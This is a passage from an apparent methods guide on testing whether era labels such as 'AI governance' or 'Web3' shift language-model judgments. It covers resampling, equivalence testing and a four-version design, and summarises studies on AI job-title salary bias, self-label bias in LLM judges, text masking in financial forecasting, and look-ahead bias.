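Repeated runs and paraphrases of one item are not separate evidence. If a tester writes five controls for each of 200 proposals, the test still has 200 items, not 1,000. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

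Bootstrapping, or resampling, handles this without a special formula:

1. Draw 200 proposals at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every version, run and control of each drawn proposal together.
3. Calculate the excess shift for this sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Kaplan resamples whole questions in this way, each with its six paraphrases. The method also accounts for the overlap between the stripped and control flips, so the tester doesn't have to assume the two are independent. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons like this.

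### Why one replacement is not enough

If the tester replaces "AI governance" with "technology policy" in all 200 proposals, the result measures the effect of that one substitution. It may not hold for other neutral replacements, even if the tester adds more proposals.

Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains it with two experimenters who each test a different random selection of nouns and verbs. Both want to draw conclusions about all nouns and verbs, but if their statistics don't account for the choice of words, each may report a result that holds only for the words they tested.

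If the tester uses $R$ replacements equally often, the variance of the average shift is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{V}{N},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the shift between replacements and $V$ is the variance from one item to another. Suppose $\tau$ is 4 points and the items contribute a standard error of 3.8 points, as in the example. With one replacement, the combined standard error is 5.5 points. A hundred times as many proposals would reduce it only to 4.0, whereas three more replacements would reduce it to 4.3 with the original 200 proposals.

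A mixed-effects model can estimate both kinds of variation at once, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends such models for evaluations of language models. For a yes-or-no verdict, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{fund})}{P(\text{reject})} = \alpha + \beta\,x + u_{\text{item}} + v_{\text{replacement}},$$

where $x$ is 1 for the stripped version and 0 for the control, $\beta$ is the average effect of stripping, and the $u$ and $v$ terms let items and replacements differ. With only two or three replacements, the estimate of their spread will be very poor, so it's better to report the shift for each phrase separately. The same reasoning applies to the labels. A test of "AI governance" alone can't support a claim about era labels in general, even with ten good replacements.

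### When the test finds no difference

The control rewording in the example had a McNemar statistic of 0.17, which is far from significant, but it may still have changed the funding rate. The 95% interval for its net shift runs from −5.8 to 3.8 points, so the rewording could have lowered the rate by 5 points.

To show that conclusions held, the tester needs an equivalence margin $m$, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the shift is above $-m$, and the other whether it is below $+m$. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The control in the example narrowly fails with a margin of 5 points, because its 90% interval is −5.03 to 3.03.

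The margin should depend on the decision the results will inform. Across 200 proposals, five percentage points is ten grants, which a foundation might consider far too many. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose a margin of 5 points because the gap between two groups of models it compared was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a 5% margin, which was less useful because it equalled the threshold the paper had set for a meaningful effect, so passing the test didn't clearly rule out such an effect.

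A shift can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. All were 4.8 points or less, within the paper's 10-point equivalence margin. The right way to report a similar result in an era-label test would be to say that stripping the labels had a real but small effect.

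Equivalence usually takes many items. If the true difference is zero, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2\,V}{m^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the 5% error rate of each test, $\beta$ is the chance of failing to show equivalence when it exists, and each $z$ is a cut-off from the normal distribution. For 90% power, $\beta$ is 0.10 and both cut-offs are 1.645. The variance per proposal in the example, treating the shifts as independent, is $V = 0.17 + 0.12 = 0.29$. With a margin of 5 points,

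$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2 \times 0.29}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}255,$$

so the tester should plan for roughly 1,260 proposals. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. If the true excess shift were 2 points instead of zero, the test would need about 2,760, because the result would have less room before it reached the margin. If as many flips overlapped as in the 13-proposal case above, about 700 would be enough.

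The formula halves $\beta$ because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. Singh's sample-size formula omits this step, so its tables give about 60% power rather than the stated 80% when the true difference is zero.

With only 200 proposals, even an observed excess shift of zero would have a 90% interval of ±6.3 points and so fail the 5-point test. A sample this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift only if the shift is about 10.7 points or more. Many published comparisons are also inconclusive. Singh examined 1,398 comparisons between older compressed models and their originals, and 69% showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

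A tester with too few items can still report what Kaplan calls an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the control in the example, it is ±5.03 points. Readers can then judge whether a shift of that size would matter to them.

### Rankings and numerical estimates

When the model produces a ranking, the tester can track the position of one option instead of a verdict. If stripping moves AI governance from second to fourth, the shift for that list is two places down. The flip rate can include any change in position, or only changes that matter, such as dropping out of the top two. To compare whole rankings, the tester can count the pairs of options whose order reversed. Five causes form ten pairs, so if two neighbouring causes swap places, one pair in ten has reversed.

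One list counts as one item, even if the model ranks it a thousand times. To make a claim about how the model ranks AI governance in funding decisions, a tester needs many lists that place AI governance beside different causes.

Some prompts let the model choose which options to include. Trabelsi and colleagues, in their study of pro-AI bias, asked for five recommendations and reported how often AI appeared and its best position when it did. AI appeared in 75% of lists, with an average position of 1.23. Average position can mislead without the frequency. If an option comes first in half the lists and fifth in the rest, its average position is 3. If stripping removes it from every list where it came fifth, its average position rises to 1, even though it now appears in half as many lists.

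Numerical estimates, such as salaries or costs, work better as ratios. Suppose stripping doubles one estimate and halves another. The average percentage change is +25%, although the two changes are equal and opposite. Logarithms avoid this. For positive estimates $y_i^S$ and $y_i^C$ from the stripped and control versions of item $i$, the excess change is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\frac{y_i^S}{y_i^C}\right) - 1.$$

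If stripping lowers estimates by 12% on this scale and the control lowers them by 2%, the excess is $0.88/0.98 - 1$, or about −10%. Trabelsi and colleagues used the same kind of average to compare salaries under two job titles, and resampled whole pairs of jobs to get the interval. For numbers that can be zero, they added one to each value before taking logarithms. The flip rate should count only changes above a threshold here, such as 10%, because almost any rewording will alter an exact figure slightly.

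### What to report

Of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited, none stated a margin in advance, and none released the item-level results needed to check it. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) also asks researchers to publish their full prompts and settings and the date they used the model. For era-label stripping, a report should disclose:

- every prompt in every version, and the frozen list of labels and replacements
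- the exact model version, provider, run dates, temperature, reasoning setting and system prompt, including any date in it
- the number of items, labels, replacements per label, controls per item and runs per version
- the decision rule and equivalence margin, when the tester fixed them, and any comparisons added later
- the flips in each direction for repeated runs, controls and stripped versions, with the excess shift and its interval
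- the extraction rule, and the number of unclear answers and refusals in each version
- the individual answers, with item numbers that let others pair them.

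## Telling a label effect from lost information

In the invented funding example, replacing the era labels with neutral words lowered the model's funding rate much more than the control rewording did. The larger drop could be a label effect, or it could come from lost information if the neutral words left out something a careful funder would want to know.

Rerunning the same two versions can't show whether a changed conclusion comes from losing the label or losing the information it carried, because the original version has both and the stripped version may have neither.

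### A four-version design

A tester can separate them by varying the label and the information independently. No published experiment appears to have done this with era labels, so the design below is only a proposal. It uses a variant of the earlier staffing question:

> A Web3 company plans to double its staff because sign-ups doubled last month. On a scale from 1 to 10, how risky is this plan?

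"Web3" tells the reader something useful here. The company's income probably depends on tokens whose price can fall quickly, and that makes hiring riskier. The tester writes this fact as a sentence that avoids the label: "It earns most of its income from fees on digital items that its users trade, so it earns less when their price falls." There are then four versions of the item:

| | Fact omitted | Fact stated |
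|---|---|---|
| **Label present** | "A Web3 company plans..." | "A Web3 company plans...", plus the sentence about fees |
| **Label absent** | "An online services company plans..." | "An online services company plans...", plus the sentence about fees |

Let $Y_{LF}$ be the average risk rating, where $L$ is 1 if the label is present and $F$ is 1 if the fact is stated. The label makes a difference of

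$$G_0 = Y_{10} - Y_{00} \quad \text{without the fact, and} \quad G_1 = Y_{11} - Y_{01} \quad \text{with it.}$$

$G_0$ is the gap in the ordinary two-version test. $G_1$ is the gap when both prompts state the fact, so it estimates the label effect. The difference $G_0 - G_1$ estimates how much of the original gap comes from lost information.

Here are five patterns a tester might see. **All the ratings are invented**, and the differences in each pattern are assumed to exceed those from the control rewordings.

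| Pattern | Web3, no fact | Online services, no fact | Web3, fact | Online services, fact | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Information loss |
| B | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 | Label effect |
| C | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 | Some of each |
| D | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | The label suggested something worse than the fact |
| E | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | The label changes how the model reads the fact |

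In pattern A, the model had already inferred the fact from "Web3", so stating it changes only the rating of the online services company. The model's original answer was reasonable, and the problem was that the neutral replacement left out the fact. In pattern B, stating the fact raises both ratings by half a point, so the gap stays at 1.5 points. In pattern C, 0.6 points of the gap come from the label and 0.9 from lost information.

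Pattern D has the same two gaps as pattern A, but the Web3 rating changes. Given only the label, the model inferred a risk greater than fees that depend on prices, perhaps fraud, and it dropped that inference when told how the company earns its money. The tester should therefore report all four averages, because a sound inference and a false one can produce the same two gaps.

The ordinary test would miss pattern E because the ratings are equal until the prompt states the fact. Subtracting the gaps also gives an "information loss" of −1 point, which can't be interpreted as a share of the change.

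### Problems with the design

The tester has to decide which facts to state, and can start with the questions that only readers of the original version asked during the blind equivalence check.

A label usually implies more than one sentence can state. If "Web3" also suggests young founders and thin accounting records, and the tester states neither, $G_1$ will include the effect of that missing information and overstate the label effect. Re-identification can instead shrink $G_1$, even if the label has a strong influence, because a model given a description of fees on tradable digital items may well infer Web3 anyway. So the recovery check needs to cover the version with the fact and no label, where the clues are strongest.

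Both versions can also state the disputed failure record of Web3 companies as a second fact, for example that half of similar companies closed within three years. If the gap between the versions then vanishes, the label affected the model's conclusion by implying that record, and readers can decide whether the model should have used it.

The added sentence lengthens both fact-stated versions equally, so $G_1$ is still a fair comparison. Measuring how much the fact changed either rating requires another control, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

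The design also needs a larger sample. If the four averages have independent errors of the same size, the interval around $G_0 - G_1$ is about 1.4 times as wide as the interval around either gap. A sample just large enough to detect a change will usually be too small to estimate how much of the change is due to lost information.

### Job titles and predicted salaries

In the closest published experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether an AI-related job title raises a model's salary estimate when the rest of the prompt stays the same. They used H-1B visa applications, which US employers file to hire skilled foreign workers. A model sorted the titles into AI and non-AI, and a human expert who saw only the titles agreed with 190 of 200 labels.

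The researchers paired 495 AI jobs one-to-one with non-AI jobs from the same year, state, industry and occupation code, and at the same wage level. They then gave 11 models each job's details twice, once with its own title and once with its partner's. The details included the occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. The researchers asked only for a yearly salary in dollars.

Using the AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%, with a 95% interval of 8.99 to 11.35%. The effect was similar in the seven openly available models (10.54%) and the four commercial ones (9.54%). The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, so the effect isn't confined to old systems, although the researchers turned reasoning off or down where they could.

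That 10% is not all bias, because a title can carry real information about pay. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs had wages 2.66% higher than their partners. A model that raised its estimate by 2.66% for an AI title would be right on average, and a model that ignored the title would be slightly wrong. The excess is therefore

$$\frac{1.1017}{1.0266} - 1 \approx 7.3\%.$$

The AI title adds about $12,200 to a job that a model would otherwise estimate at $120,000. The recorded premium would justify only about $3,200 of that increase.

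The recorded premium may be too low, however. The prompt asked for a salary, but these records give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation, area and level that sets a minimum for what the employer must pay. Jobs matched on occupation, state and wage level therefore tend to have similar prevailing wages. If employers pay AI specialists well above the standard rate, the real premium is larger than 2.66% and more of the models' increase is accurate.

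Even perfect pay records would not give the true salary under a swapped title. Suppose an employer advertised a job for a "software developer" and the experiment retitled it "machine learning engineer". The pay might well change if the new title meant different duties, but it might not if the employer had only changed the name. The prompt doesn't include that information, and the records contain no job with the swapped title. Trabelsi and colleagues can show that the title *caused* the models to raise their estimates, but they can't calculate how wrong any single estimate was.

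This experiment covers only the two versions of the four-version design that state the facts, and even those left out relevant facts about the employer, the duties and the wage level. A title may also hint at seniority, and the swap replaced the whole title because too few records had titles that differed only by an AI term. A good next test would be to repeat the swap with a full job description in every prompt. If the 10% shrank a lot, much of it probably came from the models filling in missing details.

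In another experiment, the same researchers used outcomes that are easier to check, asking models to estimate how many degrees and other credentials a US college programme awarded in a year. The models overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than for matched programmes in other areas of computing. When the prompt included a recorded figure from a previous year, the difference fell to about 15%. This supports the idea that AI associations push estimates too high, but the researchers compared different programmes rather than changing the label on the same one.

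### Labels on identical content

A label is less useful as a clue to a judge that can read everything it is rating. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate the same work differently when it is labeled as their own.

Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was one sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Because every model chose from the same sentences, a judge couldn't recognise its own writing style. The models then rated the 300 unlabelled selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

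For the main test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half the labels were false.

The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by 0.43 points, from about 4.5 under the other label to about 4.9, whether or not the labels were true. The selection's true source had no detectable effect. The content was identical and the judge had previously given the paired selections similar scores, so lost information is a much less plausible explanation here than it is for salaries.

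The unlabelled ratings also showed which label changed each model's scores. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for "your own selection" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 reliably showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. Comparing just the two labels would have shown a gap in both models, but not which label caused it.

Era labels can rarely be removed to give such a clean baseline. A selection of story ingredients makes sense without an author, but a sentence about "AI governance" needs some phrase in that position. If the model's assessment is more favourable with "AI governance" than with "technology policy", the first phrase may have raised it or the second may have lowered it. Testing several neutral replacements helps to show which.

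Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on 90 research proposals written by the models, and the effect was smaller and less uniform. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Averaging several ratings into one score could easily hide opposite shifts like these.

The experiment differs from era-label stripping in two ways. Its labels named an author rather than a period, and its four conditions crossed the label with the true author, whereas the proposed design crosses the label with the relevant facts.

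### When the masked text predicts less

Financial research has an advantage over both experiments because the outcome eventually becomes known, and researchers can then check which version of a text was more useful. Wu, Yang and colleagues used this check in *Anonymization and Information Loss* to measure the information that masking removes.

They give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but it may suggest careful cost control at a very profitable technology company. If the mask hides the company's name and the number, both announcements become the same sentence, and the model has to guess which situation it describes.

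Their framework starts with two scores for the same document, $R$ from the raw text and $A$ from the anonymised text. After rescaling both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they write

$$A = \rho R + u.$$

The anonymised score is the raw score $R$ scaled down by the correlation $\rho$, plus a remainder $u$ that is uncorrelated with $R$. The correlation measures how much of the raw assessment remains on average after masking, and $u$ measures how far masking changed the assessment of a particular document.

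Suppose a one-unit increase in the raw score $R$ predicts an increase of $\beta$ in some outcome, and the anonymised score $A$ contains no useful information that $R$ lacks. Then a one-unit increase in $A$ should predict an increase of only $\rho\beta$, and adding $A$ to a forecast that already uses $R$ should not improve it.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that S&P, a credit-rating agency, would downgrade the company within 12 months. It read each transcript in its original form and in two masked forms, one made by software that replaces names, numbers, dates and places with placeholders, and the other by an adaptation of entity neutering. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model is unlikely to have learned the outcomes from it.

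| Text | Rise in downgrade probability per standard deviation of the score | Same, with the raw score also in the forecast | Companies the model could name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.1 points | – | – |
| Placeholders | 4.7 points | −1.2 points | 67% |
| Neutered | 4.9 points | −0.7 points | 9% |

The raw score was the best predictor. Neither masked score detectably improved a forecast that already included the raw score, since both figures in the third column are within the noise. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini showed broadly the same pattern.

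The masked scores had a correlation of about 0.90 with the raw ones. The framework therefore predicts a slope of about $0.90 \times 6.1 = 5.5$ points, and the measured slopes were a little lower, though within sampling error. Two versions can agree closely even when masking has removed real predictive information, in this case about a fifth of the slope. The 90% agreement in sentiment that Engelberg and colleagues report for neutered news could likewise coexist with such a loss.

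The last column of the table also matters for era labels. GPT-4o-mini could name two-thirds of the companies behind the placeholders, yet scores on that text were no better than scores on the neutered text. These results suggest that a model may be able to identify a company when asked but not use that knowledge when scoring the text. The earlier formula for re-identification may therefore not always hold, because it assumed that a model that recovers a label answers as though the label were present. The placeholders also hid the numbers, though, so missing figures could explain part of the loss.

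To find out which details mattered, the researchers kept one type of detail at a time and masked the rest. The slope returned to 5.8 points when they kept numbers and dates, and also when they kept the names of companies and people, compared with 4.9 when they kept places. Numbers and names both helped the model, presumably because they give context for the other statements in a call.

### Missing evidence and altered readings

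Masking can weaken a forecast in two ways. The model may stop using a relevant passage, or it may draw a different conclusion from the same passage. To distinguish these cases, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to score each transcript on ten factors from S&P's rating method, such as liquidity and competitive position, and to quote the exact text supporting each score.

They then compared the quotes. For competitive position, the model gave a reason almost as often with placeholders as with the raw text, but only 34% of the original reasons kept the same supporting passage. Even when the passage stayed the same, the score often changed. When placeholders hid whose finances the text described, the risk scores for liquidity, capital structure and two other financial factors rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

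To divide the total loss, the researchers built two hybrid scores. One used the passages from the masked version but kept the raw reading of any shared passage. The other kept the raw passages but used the masked reading of the shared ones. Let $E$ be the explanatory power of a forecast based on each score. The part of the loss due to displaced evidence is then

$$\phi_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(E_{\text{raw}} - E_{\text{new passages}}) + (E_{\text{new readings}} - E_{\text{masked}})\Big].$$

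The first bracket measures the loss from changing the passages before the readings change, and the second measures it after. Averaging them avoids choosing arbitrarily which change comes first. Under both kinds of masking, displaced evidence accounted for about 41% of the loss and altered readings for about 59%.

The split depends on the passages the model quotes, which may have had little to do with its score. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a model can judge the same sentence differently once its context is removed.

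A tester can ask the model for quotes without having any outcome data. In the Web3 item, the model could quote the sentence that most influenced its risk rating. If it quotes the growth in sign-ups in both versions but rates the plan as riskier for a Web3 company, the label has changed how it interprets that growth. The four-version design can then test whether stating the relevant facts removes the difference.

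Wu and colleagues also propose a measure of disagreement for each document, $|A/\rho - R|$, which they call the anonymization gap. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well where this gap was large. A tester could calculate the same gap for rated items, using the original version's score as $R$ and the stripped version's as $A$, and then read the items with the largest gaps.

However, the gap doesn't show which version causes the error. The framework assumes that the raw score contains everything useful in the masked one, and the downgrade data supported that assumption. For era labels, the tester doesn't know whether it holds.

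### What the gap between raw and masked text measures

Wu and colleagues disagree with Engelberg and colleagues about how to interpret the raw text's advantage. The abstract on the Universidad de Chile's site describes the difference between raw and neutered text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. The argument is simple if the gap in predictive performance has two parts,

$$G = B + I,$$

where $B$ is the look-ahead bias that masking removed and $I$ is the useful information it removed. As long as $I$ is zero or more, $B$ can't be larger than $G$.

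Wu and colleagues reply that the gap can reflect information loss. On transcripts from after the training cutoff, where $B$ should be close to zero, the raw score still predicted downgrades better than the masked score. They also found no sign that the raw score predicted better on earlier calls, whose outcomes the model could have learned in training. A researcher with only pre-cutoff data might see the masked score perform worse and wrongly attribute the drop to the removal of a bias, when it came mostly from lost evidence.

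This doesn't refute the upper bound, because I and B can both be positive. But it shows that the bound may be very loose and shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the bias itself. It also doesn't show that look-ahead bias is always small. ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on a different test, summarises evidence of the bias in forecasts of share returns and capital spending, with no significant sign of it after the cutoff.

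The bound also depends on two conditions that may not hold. The first is that masking removes all of the bias. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models could often identify masked earnings calls, so some bias may remain in the masked score. If bias raised performance by 5 points, and masking removed 2 of those points and lowered performance by another 1 through lost information, the gap would be 3 points, less than the bias it is supposed to limit.

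The second condition is that hiding the names never helps, but an early experiment suggests that it sometimes does. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They simulated buying after good news and selling short after bad news, first with the original headlines and then with the company's name and products hidden.

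On news from the model's training period, hiding the names raised the average daily return on Thomson Reuters headlines from 0.107% to 0.138%, even though look-ahead bias was expected to make the original headlines do better. Headlines from a second collection showed a similar improvement, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

One example was the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan for 160 billion dollars. GPT-3.5 called this bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and the difficulty of integration. With Allergan's name hidden, it called the same news good. The shares actually rose 6%, but the deal collapsed months later. Training data about the collapse may have skewed the model's first answer about the short-term effect, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

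Among headlines from after the training period, hiding the names appeared to help with those from Thomson Reuters and hurt with the others, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The experiment gives some evidence that names can distract a model, but less that they distract current models, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

The findings may differ partly because the studies removed different things. Glasserman and Lin hid only the company and its products, while Wu and colleagues also hid amounts and dates. A headline that keeps its numbers may lose little information when the company's name is hidden. Wu and colleagues also found that, for headlines from after their models' cutoff, the raw text produced better sentiment scores than the masked text, so a newer model may also make better use of a name.

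For era labels, the gap between the ratings of the original and stripped versions can reflect a label effect, lost facts and knowledge of later events, and these can cancel out. Suppose "Web3" raises a risk rating by 1 point because of its reputation and lowers it by 1 point because the model knows that some Web3 companies did well. Both versions would receive the same rating, even though the label influenced the model in two ways.

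### Questions without a measurable right answer

Researchers can use credit downgrades to determine which version of a transcript was more useful, but they have no similar way to determine whether AI governance should rank second or fourth among five causes. That ranking depends partly on values and on events that nobody can observe under both choices.

The test can still reveal an inconsistency. Suppose the model ranks the cause second under its usual name and fourth under a spelled-out definition, with the same facts in both prompts and a difference much larger than in the controls. If the blind readers were right that both versions have the same correct ranking, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. Both could be wrong, since the correct rank might be first.

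The finance results don't support trusting the stripped version as a general rule, even if it seems free of hype. Names made forecasts of credit downgrades more accurate, but they made GPT-3.5's trading decisions worse on older news. When a ranking can't be checked against outcomes, a tester has no comparable way to tell whether the original terms made it better or worse.

Trabelsi and colleagues make a similar distinction. When models included AI unprompted in most of their lists of recommended careers, investments and fields of study, the researchers called this "prominence" because there is no authoritative list to show how often AI should appear. They used "bias" only where they could compare the models' estimates with recorded wages or degree counts.

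For the five causes, the tester should report both rankings and the wording that produced each. Averaging second and fourth place would put AI governance third, a rank it didn't get under either wording.

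## Changing the date or the model instead of the words

Replacing an era label can show that a model's conclusion depends on the wording, but not whether it depends on knowing what happened later. This item has that problem:

> It is November 2021. Should a pension fund put 2% of its assets into Web3 companies for one year?

Cryptocurrency prices peaked that month and fell by well over half in the next year. Any current model was trained on text about the crash. If it answers no both to this version and to one about "online services whose users own tradable units on a shared ledger", the conclusion has held, but both answers may come from hindsight. If it answers yes only to the generic version, the tester can't tell whether the other answer came from the general reputation of "Web3" or from the term's association with 2022. The four-version design doesn't help, because stating the facts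 of 2021 in every prompt doesn't remove the model's knowledge of 2022.

To check for hindsight, a tester can keep the original words and change the date in the prompt, the events in question or the model.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only what people knew in November 2021. Researchers can check whether such instructions work by asking about outcomes that nobody could have predicted, since a model that predicts them must have learned them from later text. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic and very close elections for this purpose in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*.

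In one test, Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, had to name each company's risks in 2020 from the openings of 1,000 earnings calls held from September to November 2019. The prompt included an instruction to consider only information up to the call. "COVID-19" still appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the name didn't exist until February 2020. Without the instruction it appeared in 12.2%, so the instruction prevented fewer than half of the mentions.

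Some of the leakage was less obvious. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of the answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% when the model used calls from 2018 to list risks for 2019. Mentions of supply chains probably rose too, but a search for words that nobody could have used at the time would not catch them.

In the election test, the model read biographies of the top two candidates in 732 US House races and named the likelier winner. The prompt again told it not to use later information. In races decided by 0.5 to 2 percentage points, the model was right 70 to 80% of the time. Sarkar and Vafa assume that nobody could reliably predict such close races, so they attribute the accuracy to memory. Biographies archived before the vote would be safer for repeating this test, because later ones may mention the winner's time in office.

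Llama-2 is several generations old, and newer models follow instructions much better. But they don't seem to have solved this problem.

### Pretended and real ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had to pretend not to know an outcome with models that didn't know it. The study used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus forecasting tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. Nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a probability for each question, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

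The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones.

If the instruction had worked, the models would have done as badly on the earlier questions as on the later ones. It closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The remaining 52% doesn't mean that the models were 52% worse or that they used hindsight on 52% of the questions.

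Two checks make it unlikely that the result arose because the later questions were harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on both sets, 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The second check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have read about.

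The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would probably work poorly for the crypto crash, which was widely reported.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. In one case the leak was plain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary. But an automated audit found no reference to later events in over 98% of the explanations that models wrote under the instruction. Models built for extended reasoning referred to later events slightly less often in their explanations than the others did, but their remaining gaps were larger (0.086 against 0.064 when they gave only a probability).

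Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions about events after the cutoff. For era labels, a tester could run the original and stripped versions of such questions, such as whether a Web3 company that announced a plan last month will carry it out. If stripping the label changes the answers about as much as it does for older questions, memory of the outcomes probably isn't the reason. The label still carries whatever reputation it had by the cutoff, so this test separates hindsight from reputation, which changing the words alone can't do.

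The drawback is a shortage of questions. The newest models have the latest cutoffs, so there are the fewest resolved events to ask them about, and a comparison of several models can use only events after the latest of their cutoffs. Waiting for more can take months or years. The training text also contains less background on recent events, and some periods are harder to predict than others. Sarkar and Vafa therefore warn that neither a drop in accuracy after the cutoff nor equal accuracy proves whether a model was using hindsight before it.

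### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev developed a check that needs no recent events and no answer key. The model receives the same economic statistics under a real past date and under a fake future one, and the tester compares the two sets of forecasts. In the paper's main example, the model forecasts the lower bound of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead:

| Part of the prompt | Real date | Fake date |
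|---|---|---|
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| Current interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Economic growth over the past year | 3.6% (first quarter of 2005) | 3.6% (last quarter of 2029) |
| Inflation | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Date to forecast | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |
| Ignore everything after (Test I) | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Ignore everything after (Test II) | May 15, 2005 | May 15, 2005 |

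In Fake Date Test I, the instruction allows the model to use only the three figures and what it knows about the world up to May 2002. That leaves it with no recent context for either date, so the two sets of forecasts should have the same distribution. If they differ, and the model isn't responding to the dates themselves, it has broken the instruction by using knowledge from after May 2002.

Test II moves the limit to May 2005 in both prompts. The model may now use everything it knows about the economy of early 2005, which is current for one forecast and 25 years old for the other. A difference between the forecasts can therefore come from context bias. A model knows the speeches, policies and news around a past date in far more detail than it will for a date after its training, so its accuracy on past dates can overstate how well it will forecast later ones, even if it never uses information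 from after the forecast date. Failing Test II points to context bias only if the model passed Test I. If it failed both, it has at least one of the two biases, but Test II doesn't show which.

The tests compare numbers instead of explanations because an explanation could look the same whether the forecast came from good judgment, luck or memory. In one printed answer, to the 2005 prompt in Test I, Kimi-K2 Instruct cited only the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast a rate of 5.0%, which was exactly the rate on May 15, 2006. Any of the three would explain that match.

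#### What the models did

The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, all openly available and among the ten highest-ranked text models on Chatbot Arena when the work began. The models forecast interest rates, inflation and growth for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. The researchers generated 100 forecasts for each version at a temperature of 0.7, which came to 144,000 in Test I alone.

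All three models failed both tests on all three variables. For Test I, the largest p-value across the nine combinations was about 0.00008 after correction for the 80 dates. The correction uses only the date with the clearest difference, so one date can make a model fail. But the forecasts differed on many dates, most noticeably around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

To see why, the researchers read samples of 20 answers for two of the dates. In November 2008, the interest rate was 1%, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession, and they forecast lower rates, inflation and growth than with the fake date of 2030. With the fake date, their answers expressed more concern about inflation. The figures for May 2021 were similar, but the models forecast higher growth with the real date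 because they associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

Kimi-K2 often mentioned stress in the financial system, which the prompt told it to ignore but which any forecaster in November 2008 knew about, so much of this isn't hindsight in the usual sense. The researchers found very few direct references to events after the forecast date. The clearest example they print is from Test II, where Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. A failure on Test I is therefore good evidence that the model ignored the prompt's limit, but weaker evidence that it used knowledge of the outcome.

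#### Passing and failing

A model can pass this test and still be biased. It might apply its limit a year too late under both dates, so the same forbidden knowledge would enter both forecasts and they would match. Two biases could also cancel out.

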